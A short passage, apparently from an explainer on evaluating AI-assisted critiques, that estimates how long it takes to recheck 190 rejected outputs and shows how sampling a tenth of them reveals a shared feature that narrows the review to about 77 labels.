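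If each recheck took the 50 minutes that CriticGPT's contractors spent on a review, 190 rechecks would take about 160 hours, though testing one specific claim should usually be faster. For advice or summaries, there may be no test to run, and experts may disagree about whether the flaw is real.

A developer who can't recheck every bad label can start by rechecking a random tenth of them. In the example, that is 19 outputs, and six or seven would turn out to be correct. That is too few to estimate the error rate well, but enough to notice that all of the correct ones contain a negative slice. The expert can then recheck only the bad labels on outputs that contain one. If a tenth of the flawed outputs also contain one, that leaves about 77 labels to review instead of 190, and those 77 include every false rejection.
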